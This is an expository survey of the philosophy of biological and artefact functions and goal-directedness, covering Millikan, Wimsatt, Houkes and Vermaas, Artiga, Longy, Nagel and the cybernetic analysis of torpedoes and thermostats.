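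Millikan herself points out a strange consequence of her theory. Suppose some scattered molecules happen to come together beside you and form an exact double of you. The double's heart pumps, its eyes guide its movements, and it scratches where it itches. But its heart is not a copy of anything and no device with a function produced it, so on her theory the heart has no proper function, and neither does the scratching. On theories that are based only on what a thing can do now, the double's heart has the same function as yours.

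Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She says that in the real world, everything so well organised for its own survival has the right history. Such organisation is therefore a reliable sign of purpose, but it is not what gives a thing its purpose. Similarly, acids turn litmus paper red, but that is not what makes them acids.

The reply shows that a strong intuition about the double doesn't refute her. But it assumes that history defines function the way atomic number defines gold. Gold's atomic structure explains why it is heavy and doesn't rust. A heart's history explains why the heart exists, but not how it keeps someone alive today, and the double's heart keeps the double alive equally well. The two sides disagree about whether history or present working is what matters.

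Nguyen offers a case that he thinks will happen. Synthetic biologists are trying to build a simple cell out of non-living molecules. It would need a program to store information and control growth, a metabolism to take in and use resources, and a container to protect the parts. By 2016, the biologist Steen Rasmussen's team had managed much of this but lacked an effective way for the DNA to copy itself. Nguyen calls the first complete cell Eve. Eve would have no parents and no history of natural selection, yet the part responsible for its metabolism would seem to have a function, since Eve would die without it.

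To answer the possible objection that the part has its function only because Eve's makers intended it, Nguyen imagines Alice, an expert who has built hundreds of such cells. After a blow to the head, Alice mixes up what the metabolic and information-storing parts do, but she still assembles the molecules correctly. She builds Steve, an exact duplicate of Eve. Alice intends Steve's metabolic part to store information, but it keeps Steve alive by handling resources, and Nguyen concludes that this is its biological function.

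Steve is a less convincing case than it looks. Alice presumably assembles the molecules this way because it worked in her earlier cells, so Steve's metabolic part may count as a copy of parts that did the same job, and Millikan could give it a proper function. This reply does not work for Eve, but Eve's makers intended the part to do what it does. Unlike the accidental double, neither cell by itself rules out both a helpful history and a helpful intention.

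Wimsatt's account gives a more complicated answer about the double. If the double appears in a city and can have children, it joins a population in which selection maintains good hearts, so its heart has a function at once. If it appears alone on an empty planet, there is no selection between organisms. But the double has a working copy of your brain, so it will soon try some berries, spit out the bitter ones and plan where to sleep. These are also forms of selection, so the double will have purposes of its own, and its heart will contribute to them by keeping it alive.

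### Self-maintenance instead of selection

Mossio and colleagues think that theories like Millikan's look in the wrong place. If a heart's function depends only on what past hearts did, then naming the function tells us nothing about the animal in front of us. They look instead at how an organism keeps itself in existence. On their account, a trait has a function when it meets three conditions:

- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to;
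- that organisation produces and maintains the trait;
- the system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart helps keep the body alive, the body builds and feeds the heart, and the lungs and kidneys contribute in other ways. This mutual dependence explains why the heart is there without appealing to ancestors or anyone's intentions. It also supplies a standard, because the organism has to behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

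The third condition is meant to exclude candle flames. A flame vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, so it helps maintain the conditions it needs. But all the chemical reactions in it contribute in the same way, by producing a single flame, so none of them has a function of its own.

The account also answers Wimsatt's question about chemicals without relying on selection. Mossio and colleagues deny that a catalyst has a function if it only makes copies of itself. They then suppose that some of the catalysts begin to make a different molecule, which forms a membrane around the rest and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The catalysts and the membrane now contribute in different ways, and both have functions. As in Wimsatt's answer, a system needs more than the ability to multiply to have functions. But the membrane would have its function the first time it formed, before selection had favoured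 anything.

Strictly, a heart has a function only if the body both produces and maintains it, and the double's body did not originally produce its heart. But the body would soon be replacing the heart's proteins, and from then on it would be hard to deny that the double's heart had a function too.

Reproduction is the main difficulty for this account. In Cummins's example, salmon die after spawning, so their sex organs do not help to maintain them. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive traits do not maintain the individual that has them, and say that the subject needs its own paper. The account also readily counts lucky uses as functions. A nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but it may have the secondary function of holding up spectacles, because seeing better can be part of a more complex way of staying alive.

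### Does a purpose have to do some good?

One can also ask why staying in existence should count as a purpose. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau compares a plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath. Both need water to continue, but water is good only for the plant, because the whirlpool cannot be better or worse off.

Bedau's target is the idea, taken from cybernetics, that a system has a goal if it tends to reach some state from many starting points and to return to it after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl does this. It rolls back to the bottom from any side, however often somebody nudges it, yet nobody thinks that it is trying to get there. The obvious remedy is to say that the marble is too simple, so Bedau tries out several extra conditions and finds something that defeats each one:

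- If the system must depend on two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band will qualify, because its length changes with the temperature.
- If two independent forces must restore the system to its state, a steel pendulum above a magnet will qualify.
- If the causes must be complex and indirect, one can hang pendulums from balloons and from each other, and let the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature.

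None of these contraptions has a goal. Bedau thinks that at least part of what they lack is value. Suppose a creature keeps its balance with an organ that works like a marble in a bowl. The motion is the same as before, but it now benefits the creature, and the organ belongs to a system with a goal.

Bedau disagrees with Wimsatt about selection, but not about whether purpose requires a mind. For Bedau, something can be good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, which don't depend on what anybody else values. The plant need not take an interest in anything. He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would require a theory of value. Wimsatt's supporters could suggest that plants have interests because selection has organised them around survival. But then value would depend on selection and could not be an alternative to it.

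A trait can also be selected for without benefiting the organism that has it. A honeybee, for example, usually dies after stinging a mammal. Bedau could say that the sting benefits the colony, provided that a colony has interests. Wimsatt requires only that the colony be a unit on which selection acts.

Andrew Woodfield's related theory also explains teleology in terms of what is good. In *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* (online 2022), Lowell Nissen objects that "good" changes its meaning in this theory. For human purposes and the functions of artefacts, it means that somebody desires the result, while for biological functions it means that the result is beneficial. Something may also appear good without being so. The difference between desired and beneficial matters for a smoker's lighter, which gives him what he wants but harms him. Bedau faces a similar difficulty if he wants one notion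 of value to cover both the lighter and the plant.

### Can the mind be left out?

In a 1993 article, Nissen rejected attempts to eliminate mind from teleology altogether, in keeping with his view that purposes depend on intentionality.

Part of the reply is that a history can give something a purpose it fails to fulfil, a feature that seems to belong only to minds. An unfulfilled wish is still a wish for that thing. Similarly, as Millikan stresses, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the purpose of pumping. A purely physical description of the diseased heart would not reveal this purpose, but a description of what hearts did in the past would. Wimsatt can say something similar without appealing to history, because he judges a trait by whether it promotes an end, and an organism may fail to attain its ends.

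But nothing in evolution corresponds to the inventor's hope for perpetual motion. If purpose requires the ability to aim at something that has never happened, Nissen is right that selection does not provide it, but if the ordering of means and ends is enough, Wimsatt is right. Biological facts cannot settle the dispute, because Nissen and Wimsatt can agree on all of them, including how kidneys evolved and what they do.

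Wimsatt's usage has the advantage of identifying something real that hens have and rusting gates lack. Without it, biologists would need another word for the end that an animal's parts are organized to serve. Its disadvantage is that people who hear of a purpose tend to assume that somebody wants something, an assumption that Wimsatt's argument does not justify.

Even Nissen's view ties purpose to consciousness less closely than it may seem to, because intentionality is different from consciousness. The traveller still intends to catch her flight during a dreamless sleep, when she is conscious of nothing.

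The accidental double is the reverse case, consciousness without purpose. If being conscious depends only on the body's present state, the double is as conscious as you are from its first moment. Yet on Millikan's theory, neither its heart nor its scratching has a purpose. So someone who accepts her theory cannot infer purpose from consciousness.

Purpose does not imply consciousness on Wimsatt's notion either. A plant's roots serve a purpose when they grow towards water, because selection has favoured roots that do, and this would be true whether or not plants feel anything. The traveller's walk to the station also serves a purpose, and she is conscious. Ascribing a purpose to something therefore leaves open whether it is conscious.

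## Functions of artefacts: designers, users and selection among designs

Wimsatt's formula for function statements includes a purpose, *P*. For the parts of an animal, he takes this purpose from selection. But an artefact may have a designer, a manufacturer and thousands of users, who may all want different things from it. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing. Nearly everyone who has used one since has wanted to talk to somebody far away, so it is not obvious whose purpose belongs in the formula.

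Philosophers have mainly explained an artefact's function by what its designer intended, by the plans people follow when they use it, or by the history of which designs people copied.

### What the designer intended

Karen Neander bases an organ's function on its ancestry. For artefacts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she thinks a thing has a function if a designer believes or hopes that it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose. An invention can therefore have a function on the day somebody makes it. Pearce (2016), in *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds*, argues that this view also works for artefacts with many makers.

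Amie Thomasson gives inventors even more authority. On her view, somebody who invents a new kind of artefact also decides what counts as successfully making one. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, compares such an inventor to a parent, who cannot be wrong about the name they give their child. She uses the story about Bell to argue that inventors lack this authority, since every telephone would be a hearing aid if Bell's intention settled the matter.

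One could say more broadly that Bell intended to turn sound into electrical signals, but Koslicki objects that this replaces what he had in mind with something vaguer. Simon Evnine has a better reply. People who deliberately use an existing thing in a new way sometimes create a new kind of artefact, so Bell invented one device and later users invented another, also called a telephone. This preserves the principle that authors decide, but it requires counting some users as authors.

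### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, begin with what people do with objects. A use plan is a series of actions, some of which involve handling things, that somebody takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, you pour water into the pot, put ground coffee in the filter, and so on. Designing is mainly working out such a plan and telling other people about it, and a designer need not describe any new object. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, therefore count Bell as a designer of the telephone, along with the engineers who adapted it for general communication and even parents who use a telephone to listen to their sleeping children.

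Their definition specifies when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object. The ascription is relative to a use plan and to an account, meaning whatever body of knowledge the person is relying on. The object's capacity to do *F* is its function when:

- the person believes that the object can do *F*, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of this;
- the person can justify these beliefs from the account;
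- the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

A coffee filter's function is to hold back the grounds because the plan for making coffee depends on this. A car's function is to carry people, not to make noise, because nobody's plan for getting to work depends on the noise. In Wimsatt's terms, the goal of the plan supplies the purpose *P*, and the plan's instructions specify much of the system and the environment.

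Houkes and Vermaas call this the ICE theory, after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary theories it draws on. It also distinguishes proper from alternative use. People use a thing properly when they follow a plan that their society has made standard, usually because recognised designers devised it. But a standard plan may be ineffective, since designers make mistakes, and this is roughly how the theory allows for malfunction.

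Requiring justification for ascribing a function creates a problem for broken artefacts. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, imagines owning a mobile phone with a ruined motherboard. He doesn't believe that the phone can make calls, so he cannot justifiably ascribe that function to it. Yet he would naturally say that it is failing to do what it is for. Houkes and Vermaas reply that what matters is whether somebody could repair it. Artiga objects that a phone could then gain a function when somebody invents a new repair technique. He adds that calling something a "repair" seems to presuppose a function that the repairer is trying to restore.

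A defender of the ICE theory could also say that it concerns when we may ascribe functions, not when things have them. Artiga himself reads the theory this way. The phone might then have a function that its owner cannot justifiably ascribe to it, but we would need another theory of what it is to have a function.

### The history of copying

Beth Preston explains the proper functions of artefacts by the history of what people have made and used. Plates have the proper function of holding food because people kept making plates that held food. People also put plates under plant pots or stack them on tofu to press out the water, and Preston explains these uses with Cummins's idea of a causal role in a system. She accepts that people who make plates intend to make them. But they have this intention because they grew up among plates, so she thinks the same social process reproduces both the plates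 and the intention.

Copying need not involve competition between designs. Artiga points out that his umbrella would have the same function even if no other type of umbrella had ever existed. People would still copy it because it keeps off rain. A theory of function should therefore not require rival designs.

Like the etiological account, this one has trouble with new inventions. Longy (2006), in *Function and Probability*, tries to solve this problem without making functions depend on intentions. In her example, Boris puts a component into a machine. On the intention view, its function is to cool the liquid passing through it if Boris thinks it is for that, and to reflect light if he thinks it is for that, even though the component and its position could be the same in both cases. Longy thinks functions are never subjective in this sense. She does not object to intentions that show in what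 people do, such as how they use a thing or which brand they buy.

The example is not decisive, because Boris's behaviour would probably reveal his intention eventually. He would replace the part when the liquid overheated if he wanted a cooler, or when its surface went dull if he wanted a reflector. But if Boris died before either happened, only his past thoughts would determine what the part was for.

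On Longy's own account, an item of type *X* has the function *F* if it has some objective property *O*, as an item of that type, such that:

1. *O* gives it a certain probability of being able to do *F* in certain circumstances;
2. the *X*s are there because of *O*.

For a heart, *O* is roughly the property of belonging to a species with the right history of selection. For the first hairdryers, *O* may be the property of being built to a design that would probably make them blow hot air, given the laws of physics and chemistry. The designer discovered this about the design and made hairdryers because of it.

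Longy argues that the probability, which allows for faulty hairdryers, is a real feature of how they are made. To keep faulty ones below 0.5 percent, a manufacturer might buy cheap materials and install a device that removes 98 percent of the defective parts, or pay for better materials. Competition and the consequences of failure help determine the acceptable rate, and buyers press unreliable brands to improve, cut their prices or disappear. By contrast, the failure rate among yellow hairdryers made in Singapore in May 1999 has no common explanation.

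Longy's definition may still rely on the designer's wishes. A hairdryer's design makes it likely to hum as well as to blow hot air, and the hot air counts as its function only because somebody wanted it. Longy allows that intentions may help cause hairdryers to exist, just as natural selection helps cause hearts to exist, and denies only that intentions are part of what "function" means. Her position is consistent, but the wishes still explain which of the hairdryer's many probable effects is its function. Her definition also excludes anything whose design could never work, such as an amulet for warding off evil spirits.

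### Artiga's two aspects

Artiga notices that appeals to intention and to copying have trouble with different objects. Nobody may intend a totem pole to strengthen a group's identity, but people may go on making totem poles because they have that effect. Amulets, on the other hand, have never warded off an evil spirit, but people do intend them to. On his dual-aspect theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artefact's function when two conditions hold:

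- people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had the effect;
- somebody with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect.

Hammers meet both conditions for having the function of driving nails. The totem pole meets only the first and the amulet only the second, so their functions are marginal. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither and has no function. Artiga requires control because nobody can turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest just by thinking about it. The control can be slight, though. Someone who knows that some plants in his garden give his neighbour an allergy, and deliberately leaves them uncut, has given them the function of annoying his neighbour.

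Longy (2007) had already argued, in *Artifacts and Organisms*, that neither intentions nor histories of selection can account for all artefact functions, but also that a theory admitting both should be dismissed, because only the histories make functions objective. Artiga replies to a related worry, that his theory has two senses of "function", by saying that it has one sense with better and worse examples, much as penguins are birds although they do not fly. The comparison is not perfect, since biologists class penguins as birds because of their ancestry and not because they have enough birdlike features. But the objection matters less for Wimsatt's formula, which has a single place for a purpose and does not require every purpose to have the same source.

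The theory may also be too permissive. If intention is enough, a tea bag could have the function of taking somebody to the moon. Artiga replies that people hardly ever form such intentions, and that some things do have functions they cannot perform. He mentions a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. Scientists who say that it cures nothing are complaining that it cannot perform its function, which is to treat illness.

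### Four difficult cases

The answers differ most on things that fail or that people use in new ways. The table shows what the simplest version of each answer implies.

| Object and proposed function | Designer's intention | Use plan | History of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first tin opener that never worked: to open tins | Yes | Only while somebody has good reason to think it will work | No |
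| A screwdriver: to lever the lids off paint tins | No | Yes, as an alternative use | No |
| A placebo pill: to cure the patient | No | Perhaps, for a patient whose doctor has misled her | No |
| Aspirin: to prevent blood clots | No, if its inventors wanted only to relieve pain | Yes | Yes, once people make tablets because of this effect |

Preston accepts the verdict about the tin opener. She recommends that we ignore our intuitions and say that a new prototype that doesn't work has no function. Koslicki objects that we would then have no grounds for calling it a tin opener.

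Longy's account suggests that a tin opener with a sound design but a blunt cutting wheel can have a function, because it belongs to a type that would probably work. If no wheel of that shape could ever cut a tin, the opener has no function. An inventor would want to know which is true, because she could fix the first problem by replacing the wheel but would need a new idea to fix the second. In either case, though, she would say that her tin opener doesn't work yet. That makes sense only if it is meant to open tins, so the designer's intention gives the best answer here.

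A person's purpose can give an object a teleological function without setting the standard by which we call the object faulty. When a painter uses a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, its function relative to his purpose is to lever up the lid. But if the tip snaps, he has no right to complain to the manufacturer, because levering up lids is not the screwdriver's proper use.

Researchers give placebos in drug trials to find out how much better a drug works than a pill with no active ingredient. Relative to the researchers' purpose, the placebo's function is to provide a comparison. If the factory accidentally puts the drug in a placebo, the placebo is faulty, even if it does the patient more good than a correctly made one. The patient wants to get better, and relative to her purpose a correctly made placebo may have no function, unless taking a pill comforts her.

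Outside a trial, a doctor might give a patient a sugar pill and tell her it is a powerful medicine. The ICE theory is about when people are justified in ascribing functions, so the patient may be justified in ascribing a curative function to the pill, since she has a plan and her doctor's word, even though the doctor is not.

Homeopathic remedies differ from the placebos used in trials because both their makers and their buyers want a cure. Preston's later work allows for such cases by identifying a thing's proper function with the effect that would make sense of how people use it, even if it never has that effect. Koslicki resists this for amulets, suggesting that if their makers and users are all mistaken about evil spirits, it may be better to class amulets as jewellery. That classification may be right, but people can still make amulets for protection even if amulets protect nobody.

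Houkes and Vermaas describe two use plans for aspirin, a high dose taken occasionally for pain and a lower dose taken daily to prevent cardiovascular problems. A doctor who prescribes the second plan is not mistaken about what the tablets are for, whatever their inventors had in mind. At first, aspirin had this new function only because of such plans. Once manufacturers began making low-dose tablets for this purpose, their intentions and the history of copying also supported the function. A low-dose tablet that doesn't relieve a headache is not defective.

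Wimsatt's formula allows us to consider different people's purposes in different cases. The designer's purpose matters when we ask what somebody was trying to make, and the user's when we ask what an object is for now. The answers conflict only if we treat each as the object's sole function.

### Working out what an unknown machine is for

In 1901, divers recovered corroded pieces of bronze machinery from an ancient shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. Nobody knows who made the machine, but researchers have worked out from its gears that turning it moved pointers that tracked the Sun and the Moon. They discovered the perspectival functions of many gears without knowing what the maker intended.

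It is harder to say whether the machine worked well. Suppose one of its pointers was usually a few degrees out. That would hardly matter if the machine was meant to show pupils how the heavens move, but it would be a serious fault in an instrument for making exact predictions. To call the error a failure, we need a standard that we cannot get from the gears alone.

We also can't tell from the gears whether the owner wanted to teach, cast horoscopes or impress guests. To find that out, we need evidence about people, such as the inscriptions on the machine. With familiar objects, we usually ask or read the instructions. *Knowledge of artefact functions* argues that our knowledge of what artefacts in general are properly for comes mainly from testimony.

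### Wholes and parts

Artefacts usually have functions as wholes, whereas in organisms usually only the parts have functions. A corkscrew has a function, and so do its handle and spiral. A fox's heart and teeth have functions, but it would be strange to ask what the fox is for.

A thing has a teleological function by contributing to a purpose beyond itself. A corkscrew's spiral grips the cork so that the corkscrew can pull it out, and the corkscrew pulls it out so that somebody can drink the wine. The heart helps to keep the fox alive, but the fox does not normally serve anybody's purposes by staying alive. If we take the survival of the fox population as the purpose, we could say that a fox contributes to it by raising cubs, but few people would call that the function of a fox.

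Some organisms have functions as wholes, and some artefacts may have none. A guide dog has a function as a whole because people trained it to lead a blind person, and a worker bee arguably has one as a member of a colony. Artiga mentions artworks and sandcastles as artefacts that may have no function. Domesticated plants are an intermediate case. The anthropologist Dan Sperber points out that seedless grapes still have the biological function of attracting eaters who will spread the plant, though people now spread it by growing new vines from old ones.

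The purpose that gives a whole artefact its function need not be the artefact's own. According to Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*, a thing with a teleological function is supposed to have some effect and thereby contribute to the goals of its originators. Capraru calls these goals "homestates", after the homing of pigeons. An artefact's originators, often the people who made it, must therefore have goals.

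An object can therefore be for something without having a goal. A corkscrew may lie next to a corked bottle for years. It is for pulling out corks the whole time, but it does nothing to open the bottle.

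## Goal-directed machines: thermostats, torpedoes and controllers

Unlike a corkscrew, a homing torpedo behaves in a goal-directed way. It steers towards a ship and turns when the ship turns. In the 1940s, machines like this led some scientists to suggest that having a goal is just a matter of how a thing behaves. If so, an observer could discover a machine's goal without knowing anything about minds or designers.

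### Steering by error

The suggestion comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) ignores what is inside an object and considers only its output (the changes it makes in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it). Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so the flight of a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

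"Purposeful" here means goal-directed, and a thing can serve a purpose without being purposeful in this sense. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final state. A gun may also serve a purpose, but its owner can fire it at random, and nothing in the way it works ties it to a target. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

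The torpedo has negative feedback, which means the difference between its present state and the goal controls its behaviour. Suppose it has an underwater microphone on each side. If a ship's propellers sound louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, then straightens as the two sounds become equal. If the ship changes course, the sounds become unequal again and the torpedo turns after it.

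Badly adjusted feedback increases the error it is meant to correct. If the rudder responds too strongly, the torpedo swings past the ship's direction, gets a stronger signal to turn back, and swings wider each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings wider and wider as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

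Some purposeful behaviour is too quick to correct midway. A frog must see a fly before snapping at it, but the snap is too fast for its eyes to guide. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback. Teleology in this sense doesn't require the future to affect the present. A torpedo that steers by sound, for example, responds to sound that has already reached it.

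Feedback explains how a torpedo reaches a ship but not why torpedoes exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of the cybernetic approach in biology made the same distinction, explaining goal-directed activity by feedback and the existence of feedback mechanisms by natural selection.

### Nagel's conditions

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague. Gerd Sommerhoff tried to be more exact in 1950. His central idea was that a single change may affect both a system's surroundings and its response so that the two effects together still lead to a certain result. When the air outside gets colder, for example, a house loses heat faster and its thermostat runs the heating for longer, so the rooms stay warm.

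The philosopher Ernest Nagel built on this work in 1961 and again in 1977. He required three things of a goal-directed system:

- **Persistence.** Within limits, the system adjusts to changes, inside or outside it, that would otherwise keep it from the goal state.
- **Plasticity.** The system can reach the goal state by different routes or from different starting points.
- **Independence.** Within limits, the value of one of the variables that govern the system at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others at that moment.

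Bedau describes one of Nagel's examples, in which a mammal's body keeps its blood at about 90 percent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the blood is back near 90 percent.

Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel used the knee jerk against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who had explained goal-directed processes as those that a program controls. The nervous system controls the reflex, but the reflex fails the test of persistence because it doesn't raise the foot another way if somebody holds the leg down.

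### Marbles and pendulums

The marble in a bowl is both persistent and plastic, and so is a pendulum that a gust of wind has set swinging. Nagel conceded that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium has both properties, and that calling all such processes goal-directed would make the term useless.

He relied on the independence condition to exclude them. When a marble is a given distance up the side of a bowl, the laws of mechanics fix the force that pulls it back, so the disturbance and the correction cannot vary separately. The same is true of a working steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms fly outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. The governor is as clear a case of a goal-directed mechanism as any, yet the independence condition seems to exclude it along with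 the marble.

Nagel replied that the match between disturbance and correction in the engine comes from how its parts are connected, not from the laws of nature alone. If somebody unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau answered that the marble's match also depends on the shape of the bowl, since the marble no longer returns if we shatter the bowl or slice off its sides. The marble therefore passes Nagel's revised test.

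Bedau also considers requiring the system's corrections to be coordinated. This would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

A heated room shows what the marble may be missing. Suppose the room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 degrees outside, a heater with a constant output of 1,500 watts keeps the room at 20. If somebody opens the window for a minute, the room cools and then returns to 20, much as the marble rolls back. But if the temperature outside drops to 0, the room settles at 15.

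Now suppose a thermostat controls a 3,000-watt heater. The heater runs half the time when it is 5 degrees outside and two-thirds of the time when it is 0, so the room stays close to 20 in both cases. At −10 the heater never switches off, and in colder weather it cannot keep the room at 20. Above −10, the heater's output depends on how far the room is from 20 degrees, whereas the constant heater's output does not depend on anything in the room.

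The 1943 classification can therefore exclude the marble in two ways. The marble gets the energy for its return from whoever pushed it up the side, so its behaviour is passive. It also has no mechanism to measure its distance from the bottom and use that distance to adjust an output. Neither requirement is enough alone. A pendulum above a battery-powered electromagnet has its own energy supply, but the magnet's current is the same wherever the bob is. A weight on a spring fits the mathematics of feedback, since the spring pulls harder the further the weight moves from its resting position, but it has no energy supply of its own.

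If we gave the pendulum a sensor that increased the current as the bob strayed, we would have built a controller. Bedau would still say that it had no goal if its behaviour was of no value to anything. But value seems more relevant to what the pendulum is for than to which state it maintains. Similarly, the thermostat left on in an empty house still maintains its set temperature, even though no one is there to benefit.

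Another option is to accept the marble as goal-directed to a very low degree. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener gave a magnetic compass as an example of purposeful behaviour, although its needle swings back much as the marble does. More recently, Daniel McShea and his colleagues have proposed that a thing is goal-directed when a larger "field" around it directs its behaviour, as a gradient of gene expression directs the cells of an embryo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics find this account too permissive.

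### A torpedo with nothing to hit

Goal-directed behaviour often fails, and sometimes it could not have succeeded. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised this problem for cybernetic accounts in 1950. Suppose a crew mistakes a flicker on a screen for a ship and fires a homing torpedo into an empty sea, where it circles until its battery runs out. There is no ship to make a sound, so the torpedo receives no signals from its goal, and it has no route to that goal, let alone several. Yet it still seems to be a ship-seeking torpedo.

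The natural reply is that the torpedo would have turned north if there had been a ship to the north, and south if there had been one to the south. Statements like this are harder to get right for animals. Israel Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. We might say that its goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But if the door opened on a bear, the dog might stay, even though it had been trying to get out. We could add "unless its goal changes", but then we would be using goals to explain what a goal is.

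The reply works better for the torpedo, which has no other aims to interfere and whose wiring makes the statements true. But part of the original idea is lost, because the torpedo's goal now depends on what it would do in situations that never arise, and the best way to find that out may be to look inside it.

Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. For a thermostat, this could be the position of the dial, which sets a target temperature even when the boiler has run out of oil. Critics doubt that a dial represents anything except to the people who read it. The simple torpedo doesn't even have a dial, only a connection between the sound it detects and its rudder.

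That connection suggests that reaching the loudest propeller-like noise is a better candidate for the torpedo's goal than hitting ships, even though sinking ships is what the torpedo is for. If a ship tows a noisy decoy and the torpedo blows up the decoy, the navy has failed to sink a ship, but the torpedo has still steered towards the loudest noise, as it does in every test.

Bedau complains that on accounts like Nagel's, a malfunctioning system would have the wrong goal. If somebody crossed the wires from a torpedo's microphones, for example, it would persistently steer away from noise, so its goal would be quiet water. That answer seems right if we separate goals from functions. The torpedo does steer towards quiet water, and it is a faulty weapon because it does so.

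### Functions without goals

Larry Wright argued for separating functions from goal-directedness in his 1973 paper on functions. He pointed out that "goal-directed" describes behaviour. People who disagree about whether a torpedo is goal-directed should look at how it behaves, such as whether it changes course when its target does. But chairs and windpipes have functions without behaving at all. Behaviour can also have a function without being goal-directed, as blinking does.

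When behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Wright's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. The goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experimenters can show with artificial lights. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because the oxygen in the water normally varies with the sunlight. Under a lamp, the plankton would presumably keep their light constant without getting a steady supply of oxygen. Similarly, the movement of the goldtail caterpillar in Wimsatt's maze is directed at light, but its function is to find leaves.

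Wright's examples refute the simple idea that a thing's function is to reach its own goal, but they do not refute every theory that explains functions by goals. In *Teleology*, Tugby defends a theory on which something performs a function precisely when it contributes to a goal of some system, which can be something other than the thing with the function. A chair contributes to the goals of the person who sits on it, and the plankton's movement contributes to their survival, if survival counts as a goal.

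Wright had a separate objection to theories like Tugby's. As Godfrey-Smith explains it, something may contribute to a goal merely by chance, and then its contribution is not a function. A dent in a torpedo's casing might happen to make the torpedo quieter and so help it reach its target, but nobody put the dent there for that reason.

### Four claims about a thermostat

Suppose a family installs a thermostat with a bimetallic strip because they want to be comfortable in their living room. They like it at 20 degrees, so they set the dial to 20. Four claims about the thermostat are then true:

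1. The strip switches the heating on and off. (This is its perspectival function.)
2. The thermostat is working properly. (This is an evaluative claim.)
3. The thermostat is for keeping the people in the room comfortable. (This is its teleological function.)
4. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. (This is its goal.)

Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true:

| What has changed | The strip switches the heating | The thermostat works properly | It is for people's comfort | It keeps the room at 20 |
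|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child turns the dial to 30. | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The strip has slipped and the room is always 5 degrees warmer than the dial says, so the family sets the dial to 15. | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| The family moves out and uses the room only to store violins. | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| An electrician adds an electronic sensor and leaves the old strip inside, disconnected. | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

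When the child turns the dial, the thermostat's goal changes to 30 degrees. The family is too hot, but an engineer would find nothing to repair. The thermostat's function is still to keep them comfortable, so they have reason to turn the dial back. In the case of the slipped strip, an engineer would find a fault even though the family is comfortable. A thermostat can also have the same goal for years while its function changes, as when the room stays at 20 degrees for the sake of the violins' wood rather than for any people.

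The first claim depends on how we describe the thermostat, which we can correctly describe as either a measuring instrument or a switch. Tugby says that the strip's function is to gauge temperature, which is its role if we describe the device as a measuring instrument.

The fourth claim is not quite accurate even on a normal day, because the thermostat responds to the temperature of its own strip. If somebody puts a hot lamp underneath it, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. Strictly, then, the thermostat's goal is to keep the strip at 20 degrees, which is usually about the temperature of the rest of the room. The lamp, like the artificial light with the plankton and the decoy with the torpedo, separates two things that normally go together, so we can see which of them the behaviour follows.

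### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

From 1971 onwards, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we ascribe goals to things because it helps us predict what they will do. He distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we work out how far the thermostat's strip bends at each temperature. From the design stance, we read the manual and assume that the thermostat works as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as a rational agent that wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder than that, and we conclude that it will turn on the heating.

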